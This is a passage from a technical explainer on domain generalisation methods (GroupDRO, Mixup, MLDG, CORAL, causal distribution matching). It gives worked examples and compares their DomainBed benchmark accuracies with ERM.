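An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually:

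q_g ← q_g · exp(η R_g) / Σₕ qₕ · exp(η Rₕ)

The step size η controls how quickly the weights move, and the division makes them sum to 1. With two groups, one training step could go as follows:

1. The groups have losses of 0.4 and 1.0 and equal weights of 0.5, and η is 0.5.
2. Multiplying each weight by its exponential gives 0.5 · e^0.2 = 0.611 and 0.5 · e^0.5 = 0.824.
3. Dividing by the sum, 1.435, gives new weights of about 0.43 and 0.57.
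4. The network's weights move against 0.43 times the first group's gradient plus 0.57 times the second's.

If the losses never changed, the second group's weight would be 0.95 after ten steps. In practice, its loss tends to fall as its weight rises, and its weight shrinks again if its loss drops below the first group's.

For a convex loss, some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as GroupDRO. This need not hold for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which GroupDRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

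The choice of groups determines which shifts the method covers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat each training domain as a group. In Colored MNIST, the colour disagrees with the label for 20% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other, so any mixture of the two has a rate between 10% and 20%. The test domain's rate is 90%, which is outside this range.

Sagawa and colleagues instead form one group for each combination of a label and a spurious attribute. Colored MNIST would then have four groups, one for each pairing of colour (red or green) and label (0 or 1). A mixture in which 90% of the images come from the two mismatched groups reproduces the test domain, so the guarantee covers that domain. However, this version works only if someone knows in advance that colour is the spurious feature and records it for every training image, so the group labels supply the causal knowledge.

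In the toxin example, GroupDRO with domains as groups relies on the symptom slightly more than ERM. Every linear rule has at least as high an error in the domain with σ² = 20 as in the one with σ² = 10, so minimising the worst loss means fitting the noisier domain alone. The resulting weights are 0.05 on the toxin and 0.95 on the symptom, compared with 0.06 and 0.94 for ERM. A domain can have the highest loss because its labels are hard to predict or because the model uses a spurious feature there, and GroupDRO does not distinguish the two cases.

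GroupDRO also loses its effect when a network fits the training data perfectly. Every group then has a loss close to zero, so a network trained with ERM already nearly minimises the worst-group training loss. Sagawa and colleagues obtained large, consistent gains in worst-group accuracy only after adding strong regularisation, either a much larger penalty on the size of the weights or early stopping.

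A proposed variant of GroupDRO adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a hyperparameter. A group of 100 examples gets ten times the adjustment of a group of 10,000. This puts more weight on small groups, where test loss tends to exceed training loss by more than in large groups.

### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on blends of two examples instead of on the examples themselves:

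x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The inputs xᵢ and xⱼ have labels yᵢ and yⱼ, written as lists of class probabilities. The blending weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. With α = 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With a small α, λ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends closely resemble one of the original inputs. Mixup approaches ERM as α approaches zero. On ImageNet, values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 reduced the error, while large values led to underfitting.

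A training step of the version for domain generalisation could look like this:

1. Draw a photograph of a cow from one domain and a sketch of a camel from another.
2. Draw λ, for example 0.7.
3. Blend the two images pixel by pixel, with 70% of the photograph and 30% of the sketch, and set the label to 70% cow and 30% camel.
4. Compute the loss on the blend and update the network as in ERM.

The original Mixup blends two examples drawn at random from a single training set. *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup* (2020) proposes blending either examples from two domains or one example from every domain at once. In ordinary classification, Zhang and colleagues found that blending three or more examples brought no further gain. They also found that blending only examples with the same label did not produce Mixup's gains, so mixing labels seems to matter.

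Mixup assumes that the label changes linearly as one input turns into another, which is an assumption about the function to learn rather than about domains. Mixup seems most likely to help when the test domain lies between the training domains, such as a drawing style halfway between photographs and sketches.

In the toxin example, the best weights for a linear model with squared error are the same under Mixup as under ERM, even if every pair combines examples from different domains. This is because blending multiplies the variances and covariances of the inputs, and their covariances with the label, by the same factor.

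*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows in two examples that Mixup can change the solution in other models. In the first, the input is −1 or 1, and the label is positive 25% of the time at −1 and 75% of the time at 1. A logistic model trained with ERM matches these frequencies. At a blended input of 0.5, it predicts 63.4%, but the blended labels average 62.5%. The best solution for Mixup is therefore a slightly flatter curve, less confident at the original inputs.

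In the second case, Y = X². Blending the examples (−1, 1) and (1, 1) in equal parts produces an input of 0 with a label of 1, but the correct label is 0. Classification has a similar problem when a blend of two examples lands on a real example from another class. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which Mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, but proves that Mixup does minimise it under mild conditions on the data.

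Mixup also does little to separate a spurious feature from an invariant one. For example, blending an image of a cow on pasture with one of a camel in the desert at λ = 0.7 keeps 70% of both the cow and the pasture, and the label becomes 70% cow. A network can predict that label from either the animal or the background. Blending helps the network learn the animal's shape only if one of the original images breaks the usual pattern, such as a cow in the desert, and ERM trains on that image too.

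Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FIXED* that Mixup does not distinguish class information from domain information, and that its random blends can add noisy examples that blur the boundary between classes. Their method instead blends features that the network has learned to make similar across domains, and adds a technique that widens the margins between classes.

The clearest benefit of Mixup is that it makes memorisation harder. Zhang and colleagues randomised half of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. By the end of training, the ERM network had memorised nearly all of the corrupted labels, with an error of 0.64% on them, and its test error was 44.6%. With Mixup at α = 32, the error on the corrupted labels was 85.7% and the test error was 12.7%.

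This matters for domain generalisation because the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties almost disappear once a network has memorised its training data. Mixup generates new blends throughout training, so its effect does not disappear in the same way. But a network that relies on pasture may get the exceptions wrong instead of memorising them.

### MLDG

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, proposed meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which simulates a change of domain during training. It adapts MAML, a method that looks for initial weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Each training step of MLDG has four parts:

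1. Split the training domains into two sets, for example photographs and cartoons in the first and art paintings in the second.
2. Compute the loss F on the first set and take a trial step, θ′ = θ − αF′(θ), where F′ is the gradient of F.
3. Compute the loss G on the second set, using the trial weights θ′.
4. Return to the original weights θ and update them to reduce F(θ) + βG(θ′).

In MLDG, α is the size of the trial step and β is the weight on the second set. The update takes more computation than in ERM because θ′ contains a gradient, so differentiating G(θ′) requires second derivatives.

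A first-order expansion shows what the trial step contributes. If α is small, then

G(θ − αF′(θ)) ≈ G(θ) − α F′(θ)·G′(θ)

and the whole objective is approximately

F(θ) + βG(θ) − αβ F′(θ)·G′(θ)

With β = 1, the first two terms are a form of ERM. The last term rewards weights where the two gradients point in similar directions, so an update that helps one set of domains also helps the other.

Suppose a network has one weight for shape and one for grass, and the gradient on the first set is (−1, −1), so increasing either weight reduces the loss. If the gradient on the second set is also (−1, −1), the dot product is 2, which lowers the objective by 2αβ. If grass is misleading in the second set and the gradient there is (−1, 1), the dot product is zero and does not lower the objective.

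MLDG can therefore discourage a feature whose relation to the label reverses between training domains. It does not discourage a spurious feature whose relation only varies in strength, such as grass in the two-country example. The same limit appears in the toxin example, where the derivative of the error with respect to the symptom's weight at the causal rule Ŷ = X₁ is −20 in one domain and −40 in the other. Increasing that weight reduces the error in both, so a gradient step in either domain moves the model away from the causal rule.

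MLDG assumes that the training domains differ from each other in ways similar to how they differ from the test domain. Three training domains give only three ways to hold one out, which is little variety. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that meta-learning performs well when there are very many domains.

Li and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered on PACS, using AlexNet, an older network with far fewer layers than the networks used in later benchmarks.

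| Training method | Average accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 67.2% |
| MLDG without the trial step (α = 0) | 67.9% |
| MLDG applied only to the final layers | 68.9% |
| MLDG | 70.0% |

The trial step accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.8 points that MLDG gained over ERM. The paper gives no standard errors for these figures, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the experiment were repeated.

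The variant MLDG-GN is close to IRMv1, a causally motivated method. It replaces G(θ′) with the squared length of the gradient of G at θ′, so it penalises a network that could still improve on the held-out domains. IRMv1 also penalises a gradient, but takes it with respect to a single multiplier of the predictions. Li and colleagues proposed MLDG-GN two years before IRM, without a causal argument. It scored 67.5% on PACS, barely above ERM. In a simulation of balancing poles of different lengths, however, it had the best average score, 175 out of 200, compared with 165 for MLDG and 97 for pooled training.

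As with IRMv1, the effect of MLDG fades once the network fits all the training data, because the gradients F′ and G′, and therefore their dot product, approach zero.

### CORAL

Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises differences between the feature distributions of two domains. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, developed the version for deep networks, which adds this term to the classification loss:

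L_CORAL = (1/4d²) ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F

Here d is the number of features, C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of those features in the two domains, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. A hyperparameter λ sets the weight of the penalty.

With a single feature, each covariance matrix is a variance. If the feature has a variance of 4 in photographs and 2 in sketches, the penalty is (4 − 2)²/4 = 1. Training can reduce the penalty by making the feature vary less in photographs or more in sketches. It can also shrink the feature in both domains. Halving all its values changes the variances to 1 and 0.5 and the penalty to about 0.06, although the variance in photographs is still twice that in sketches. Sun and Saenko point out that a network could even reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same point. The classification loss counteracts this because reducing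 it requires features that differ between classes.

Sun and Saenko designed the method for one labelled training domain and one unlabelled test domain. On photographs of office objects, it raised average accuracy in the test domain from 70.1% to 72.1%. In domain generalisation the learner has no test images, so CORAL compares the training domains with one another, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version matches the means as well as the covariances. A training step is then as follows:

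1. Draw a batch of examples from each training domain and compute their features.
2. Compute the classification loss on all the examples.
3. For each pair of domains, compute the squared differences between the feature means and between the covariances.
4. Add these differences to the classification loss, multiplied by λ, and update the network.

This version assumes that features which match across the training domains will also match in the test domain and keep the same relation to the label.

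The CORAL penalty can miss differences between distributions because it uses only second-order statistics, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. For example, a feature might be −1 or 1 with equal probability in one domain, and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in another. The distributions have different shapes, but their means and variances are the same, so the penalty is zero.

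CORAL also ignores the labels. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in every domain, so a feature that encodes colour has the same mean and variance everywhere and CORAL does not penalise it. The label that goes with red changes between domains. Matching features within each class would expose this change, but CORAL matches them over all classes together.

The same property gives CORAL one advantage over IRMv1 and V-REx. Its penalty can still influence a network that has memorised its training set, because fitting every training label does not by itself bring the penalty to zero.

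### Matching the method to the causal structure

A causal model can show when a non-causal method should work. Wang and Veitch use three causal structures to analyse methods that match distributions, such as CORAL. Of the three, CORAL suits the confounded-outcome structure, where a hidden factor affects both the label and the nuisance, as in their example of product reviews.

Suppose half of book reviews and half of electronics reviews are detailed, while 70% of book reviewers and 40% of electronics reviewers are upbeat. A feature that equals 1 for detailed reviews has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 in both domains, so CORAL does not penalise it. CORAL does penalise a feature that equals 1 for upbeat reviewers, because its mean is 0.7 for books and 0.4 for electronics. This penalty is right because a reviewer's mood does not make a review more helpful, and the association between mood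 and the label changes between products.

Even so, keeping the right features does not guarantee accurate predictions in this structure. The hidden factor can affect the label directly, so the relation between detail and helpfulness may differ between products. Wang and Veitch find that, without further assumptions, there may be no single predictor that is best in every domain, so their theoretical guarantees are weakest for the structure that suits CORAL.

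In another of their examples, matching discards a true cause. It has a confounded-descendant structure with three variables, each either −1 or 1:

- X₁ is the cause. It equals 1 in 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% of cases in the four training domains.
- The label Y equals X₁ with probability 75% in every domain.
- X₂ is an effect of Y. It equals Y with a probability between 80% and 95% in training, but only 10% in the test domain.

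A predictor should use X₁ and ignore X₂. But the mean of X₁ is −0.8 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second, so any feature computed from X₁ alone that distinguishes its two values also has different means in the two domains. If CORAL's penalty is strong enough to force the means to match, a feature computed from X₁ alone can carry no information about X₁. Similarly, in the toxin example, using the toxin itself as a feature gives a CORAL loss of (20 − 10)²/4 = 25.

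Causally motivated methods can also fail if they assume the wrong causal structure. Wang and Veitch trained IRM on these data and on a second simulation, in which Y causes both X₁ and X₂ and the share of each label varies between domains. They also tested a version of IRM that first reweights the examples so that each label has the same share in every domain.

| Causal structure | IRM | IRM with rebalanced labels |
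|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes the label | Uses only X₁ | Outputs zero for every input |
| The label causes X₁ | Uses both X₁ and X₂ | Uses only X₁ |

The versions that use only X₁ reach the best possible test-domain accuracy, 75%. Researchers routinely rebalance labels when they use IRM, often without reporting it. The table shows that rebalancing determines which causal structure the method suits. In the original Colored MNIST the labels are balanced in every domain, so both versions work and the experiment does not reveal the difference.

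Wang and Veitch consider many benchmark tasks to be anti-causal, meaning the label causes the features. For these tasks, the right condition is to match features within each class. They cite a 2020 domain adaptation study by Tachet des Combes and colleagues in which this consistently worked better than matching over all classes together. They also show that, for such tasks, a predictor trained on the invariant features stays close to optimal in a new domain as long as the share of each label does not change much.

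This analysis does not cover GroupDRO and Mixup in the same way. GroupDRO assumes the test data are a mixture of the training distributions, and Wang and Veitch describe methods of this kind as complementary to invariant learning. Their theorem on data augmentation applies to changes that affect only the nuisance factor, such as the lighting in a photograph. It does not apply to Mixup, which changes the object and the label as well as the background. Wang and Veitch also leave open how often real domain shifts have the kind of invariant structure they study.

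### A causal derivation of distribution matching

*Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues, 2022) derives the principle behind CORAL from a causal model. In this model, the label Y and the domain D are independent, and neither causes the other. Both can affect hidden factors such as shape, colour and background, which together determine the image X. The network computes a representation Z from X.

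They call Z invariant if D has no total causal effect on it, meaning that intervening to change the domain would not change the distribution of Z. Intervening on a variable usually differs from observing it, because whatever caused the variable may also affect others. Nothing causes D in this model, so setting the domain to d gives the same distribution of Z as observing examples from domain d. Z is therefore invariant exactly when P(Z | D = d) is the same for every d. CORAL approximates this condition by matching means and covariances across domains.

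The derivation depends on the label and the domain being independent. If cows appear in 50% of the images in one domain and 80% in another, a perfect cow detector that outputs 1 for cows and 0 otherwise has means of 0.5 and 0.8, and this difference increases the matching penalty. Matching within each class avoids the problem. When the label shares are equal across domains, features that match within each class also match overall, so Chevalley and colleagues' result is compatible with Wang and Veitch's condition for anti-causal problems.

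Their algorithm, CausIRL, compares random mixtures of domains instead of pairs of domains:

1. Draw the same number of examples from each training domain.
2. Cut each domain's examples at a random point, and put the first part in one batch and the rest in another.
3. Compute a single distance between the features of the two batches, and add it to the classification loss.

With five training domains, this replaces ten pairwise distances with one. The distance can be CORAL's or another measure, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Both batches usually contain examples from every domain, so the penalty is milder than if domains were compared directly. Chevalley and colleagues wanted a milder penalty because some hidden factors depend on both the label and the domain, and removing them completely makes the label harder to predict.

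They illustrate this trade-off with a simulation in which Y and D are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the network sees three factors:

- G₁ = Y + noise
- G₂ = 2Y + 2D + noise
- G₃ = D + noise

With the strongest penalty, a classifier could no longer identify the domain from the features, but label accuracy was only 54.2%. Chevalley and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a strong correlation between Y and D, but their equations rule out such a correlation. With noise of variance 1, a classifier could reach about 69% accuracy using only G₁, which does not depend on the domain. The strong penalty therefore seems to have removed useful information that was already invariant.

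Chevalley and colleagues also compared CausIRL with the usual pairwise penalties on the seven image datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 64.9% | 69.4% |
| MMD | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| CausIRL with MMD | 64.1% | 69.2% |

Replacing CORAL with its causally derived version barely changed accuracy. The causal version of MMD improved much more on plain MMD, but 2.2 of the 3.4 points gained under cross-validation came from DomainNet, where plain MMD's accuracy varied widely between runs. Chevalley and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for the gain, that the causal version's penalty is easier to optimise with many domains. ERM was more accurate than all four methods in the table on two further datasets, one of tumour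 tissue from different hospitals and one of cells from different experimental batches.

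## DomainBed: nine methods under the same conditions

IRM, GroupDRO, Mixup, MLDG and CORAL were introduced in separate papers that used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters, so their reported accuracies are not comparable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, an open-source test suite, to train and tune all the methods in the same way.

The study has two versions with different results. The first, released in July 2020, covers nine methods: ERM, IRM, the four non-causal methods and three others that match feature distributions across domains, as CORAL does. The second, published at the ICLR conference in 2021, covers fourteen methods, including V-REx, and reports results from new training runs.

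### Datasets and protocol

DomainBed contains seven image datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 levels of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
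| Terra Incognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, a new domain probably does not change an image's correct label. If Ahuja, Wang and colleagues are right, IRM should have little to correct in those six datasets.

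For each method and each test domain, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split every domain into a large part (80%) for training and final testing, and a small part (20%) for choosing hyperparameters.
2. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings and train a network with each.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks by each of the three selection rules, and measure its accuracy on the test domain.

The three repetitions of the whole study brought the total to 45,900 networks. On the five datasets other than the MNIST ones, the networks started from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. All methods augmented these datasets in the same way, with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale.

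The random settings cover a wide range: IRM's penalty weight λ, for example, varies from 0.1 to 100,000. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, so a method can match ERM simply because its penalty weight is close to zero.

### Results of the first release

The table gives accuracy in per cent under training-domain validation, with standard errors.

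| Dataset | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Mixup | MLDG | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.9 ± 0.1 | 51.6 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 77.2 ± 0.6 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 77.1 ± 0.4 | 77.7 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 84.8 ± 0.6 | 86.0 ± 0.2 |
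| OfficeHome | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.1 | 68.2 ± 0.1 | 68.6 ± 0.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 47.9 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 46.1 ± 0.8 | 46.4 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 39.6 ± 0.1 | 41.8 ± 0.4 | 41.8 ± 0.2 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 67.2 |

CORAL, Mixup and MLDG average higher than IRM, but GroupDRO averages lower. The three distribution-matching methods left out of the table average between 66.1% and 66.8%, also slightly above IRM.

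The release gives no standard errors for the averages. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the standard error is about 0.15 points for CORAL and 0.36 for IRM. CORAL's lead of 0.2 points over ERM is then no larger than the standard error of the difference. Its lead of 1.2 points over IRM is about three standard errors, and IRM's lead of 0.5 points over GroupDRO is just over one standard error. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard error, so even the gap between CORAL and IRM is less certain than three standard errors would usually imply.

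Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM is 6.1 points behind CORAL. This adds 0.9 points to the difference between their averages. Over the other six datasets, Mixup averages about 71.7%, CORAL 71.4%, ERM 71.3%, IRM 71.1%, MLDG 71.0% and GroupDRO 70.9%. IRM is then ahead of two of the four non-causal methods, and less than one point separates the highest average from the lowest.

GroupDRO also does badly on DomainNet, but its results there hardly vary between repetitions, whereas IRM's vary a great deal. In the published version's results by test domain, GroupDRO is 8 to 13 points behind ERM on clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches, 3 points behind on quick drawings and 1 point behind on infographics. This may be because infographics, which mix pictures with text, have the highest training loss, so that GroupDRO concentrates on them whenever they are in the training set,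 at the expense of the other domains. However, ERM reaches only 19% on infographics and 12% on quick drawings, so GroupDRO also has less accuracy to lose there.

The order changes again on individual datasets. IRM has the highest accuracy of the six methods on VLCS and the second highest on Terra Incognita. The clearest advantage for a non-causal method is on OfficeHome, where Mixup is 1.5 points, or about three standard errors, ahead of ERM.

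### How the selection rule changes the order

Here are the averages from the first release under all three selection rules, in per cent. The last row leaves out Colored MNIST.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Mixup | MLDG | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
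| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Oracle selection, six datasets | 70.7 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

With oracle selection, IRM has a higher average than ERM and all four non-causal methods. Its lead over CORAL is 0.1 points and depends entirely on Colored MNIST, where IRM scores 70.2% and the non-causal methods score between 57.6% and 61.2%. Without that dataset, IRM has the lowest average in the table, about two points below CORAL. This gap is about six standard errors. About half of it comes from DomainNet, and most of the rest comes from PACS and Terra Incognita.

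Training-domain validation hides IRM's strength on Colored MNIST because a network that uses colour is more accurate on the training domains. The average of 52% combines very different results. In the published version, ERM scores 71.7% and 72.9% on the two domains where colour usually agrees with the label, but 10.0% on the domain where it usually disagrees. When ERM is tested on either of the first two, the training set includes that last domain. Colour then agrees with the label in only about half of the pooled examples, so ERM learns to use shape without any invariance penalty.

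With oracle selection, IRM reaches 58.5% in the reversed domain and V-REx reaches 55.2%. ERM reaches 28.7%, and GroupDRO, the best non-causal method, reaches 36.8%. So the causally motivated penalties reduce reliance on colour, but both results are far below the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would achieve.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation works badly on Colored MNIST. ERM's accuracy there falls from 52.0% to 34.2% in the first release, which accounts for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point drop in its average. When the test domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, cross-validation trains a network on one of the two remaining domains and checks it on the other. A network that relies on colour scores 10% or 20% in this check, while one that guesses at random scores 50%. The procedure therefore favours settings under which the network learns almost nothing, which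 would explain why ERM's test accuracy in this domain is 50.0% in the published version.

### The published version

The published study trained 58,000 networks. The averages below are percentages, and the last column gives the average under training-domain validation, excluding DomainNet.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Cross-validation | Oracle selection | Without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
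| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 70.6 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 71.8 |

Under training-domain validation, the order is nearly the same as in the first release. CORAL has the highest average, GroupDRO has the lowest, and the two causally motivated methods are about one point below ERM. DomainNet again accounts for most of that gap. V-REx scores 33.6% on it and ERM scores 40.9%, but their averages over the other six datasets are practically equal.

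The oracle results changed much more. IRM's average fell from 69.2% to 66.9%, below all four non-causal methods. Half of this drop comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 36.0% in the first release and 28.0% in the published version, with a standard error of 5.1 points. The published score is lower than IRM's 33.9% under training-domain validation, although oracle selection uses test data. This is possible because oracle selection uses only the final state of each network, whereas training-domain validation can use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training.

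Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method improves on ERM's average by more than one point under the same selection rule. None of the improvements was statistically significant in a t-test at the 5% level. They recommend ERM as a safe choice, or CORAL because it had the highest average. They also warn that this negative result holds only for the setting they tested.

Twenty random settings seem to be enough for ERM. In a search on PACS with 100 settings, ERM scored 85.2% under training-domain validation, compared with 85.5% in the main study. Its oracle result rose from 86.7% to 88.0%, as one would expect if having more networks makes it more likely that one suits the test domain.

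### Why ERM does so well

In the first release, ERM's accuracy was higher than the best previously published on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and OfficeHome (67.5% against 65.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this is due to a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They add that the same techniques might also improve competing methods.

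The published version tests two of these reasons by training ERM with and without augmentation on ResNet-50 and on the smaller ResNet-18. The larger network raised average accuracy by 3.7 points across all seven datasets, or about 5 points when the two MNIST datasets, which use a different network, are excluded. That 5-point gain is several times larger than most differences between methods.

Augmentation added only 0.5 points on average. With ResNet-50, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points on Terra Incognita and 2.3 on PACS but lowered it slightly on VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. ResNet-50 had already been pretrained with augmentation, which may explain the small average gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that the accuracy of ImageNet-pretrained networks in new domains depends mainly on their accuracy on ImageNet.

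A method can also score higher in its own paper than under shared conditions. RSC, which repeatedly switches off a network's most active features during training, scored 87.8% on PACS in its original paper. In DomainBed it scored 85.2%, slightly less than ERM.

### Information from pretraining

Pretraining can give a network information about the test domain before it sees any of the training domains. PACS, for instance, tests networks on photographs of dogs and horses, and ImageNet contains many labelled photographs of animals. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this effect by comparing two ways of training ResNet-50 with ERM:

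- Linear probing keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer.
- Fine-tuning updates the whole network, as DomainBed does.

If fine-tuning teaches the network useful things about new domains, it should be the more accurate of the two.

| Test data | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, photographs | 79.7% | 75.7% |
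| OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| VLCS, average | 76.0% | 77.1% |

Fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy on sketches, which look least like ImageNet, but reduces it on OfficeHome. Of the seven methods in the published DomainBed table above, only CORAL (68.7%) and Mixup (68.1%) beat linear probing on OfficeHome. Most of the accuracy on this dataset therefore seems to come from ImageNet pretraining. Wong and colleagues also use fixed pretrained features in their comparison.

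Yu and colleagues argue that this makes the ranking of methods unreliable, because a method can score well by preserving more of the pretrained features rather than by learning more from the training domains. They recommend starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. With a self-supervised ResNet-50 (MoCo-v2), linear probing on OfficeHome reached only 43.4% and fine-tuning reached 57.3%.

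They take this reversal as a sign that less information leaks from self-supervised pretraining. Another possible reason is that self-supervised features are less suited to a linear classifier than supervised features, which are trained together with a linear last layer. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Re-runs with other pretrained networks

Yu and colleagues retrained ten methods with MoCo-v2 and with MoCo-v3, a self-supervised vision transformer (a newer type of image network). They left out MLDG and V-REx. Their averages cover PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and NICO++, whose domains are backgrounds and conditions such as grass or water. Most of the figures underlying the first column below come from DomainBed.

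| Method | Supervised ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| GroupDRO | 67.6% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| Mixup | 69.6% | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

CORAL and Mixup still match or beat ERM, and IRM and GroupDRO still fall below it, but IRM's deficit shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.2 in both re-runs. With the transformer, the best and worst of the first five methods differ by only 0.6 points, less than two standard errors. CORAL has a clear advantage only with MoCo-v2, where it beats ERM by 2.1 points, mainly because of its results on OfficeHome and NICO++. SWAD's weight averaging gives the highest accuracy in every column.

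IRM's improvement comes mainly from DomainNet. With MoCo-v2, IRM scores 39.1% there and ERM 39.3%, while GroupDRO is still 3 points behind ERM. Yu and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on this dataset because the training loss had not converged after the 5,000 steps used before. Short training may therefore partly explain IRM's low DomainNet score in the original study. The re-run also changed the pretraining, tried fewer hyperparameter settings and tested each network on two domains at once, so longer training is not the only possible cause of the improvement.

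Mixup's lead on OfficeHome is the most consistent result for a non-causal method. Mixup beat ERM by 1.5 points in the first release, 1.6 in the published version, 3.2 with MoCo-v2 and 2.0 with the transformer.

To test whether self-supervised pretraining gives more trustworthy rankings, Yu and colleagues also trained the methods from random weights on the two largest datasets. They compared the resulting ranking with the ranking under each type of pretraining, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The rank correlation was 0.26 for supervised pretraining, and 0.58 and 0.60 for the self-supervised MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3. None of these is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.65 with ten methods.

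Two studies from 2026 give less favourable results for the causally motivated methods. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, trained ERM, IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO and CORAL on three of the datasets. In one part of the study, they averaged the accuracy of ERM and V-REx over three hyperparameter settings instead of choosing the best one. V-REx scored 57.6% on OfficeHome, compared with 65.8% for ERM, and 40.5% on Terra Incognita, compared with 46.2% for ERM. In the published DomainBed results, which do choose a setting, the two methods differ by at most 0.3 points on these datasets. This suggests that V-REx can match ERM when tuned, but that an arbitrary setting is much more likely to harm V-REx than ERM.

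Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a checkpoint in these runs: by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains and by accuracy on a held-out domain. The two gave average test accuracies within 0.6 points of each other.

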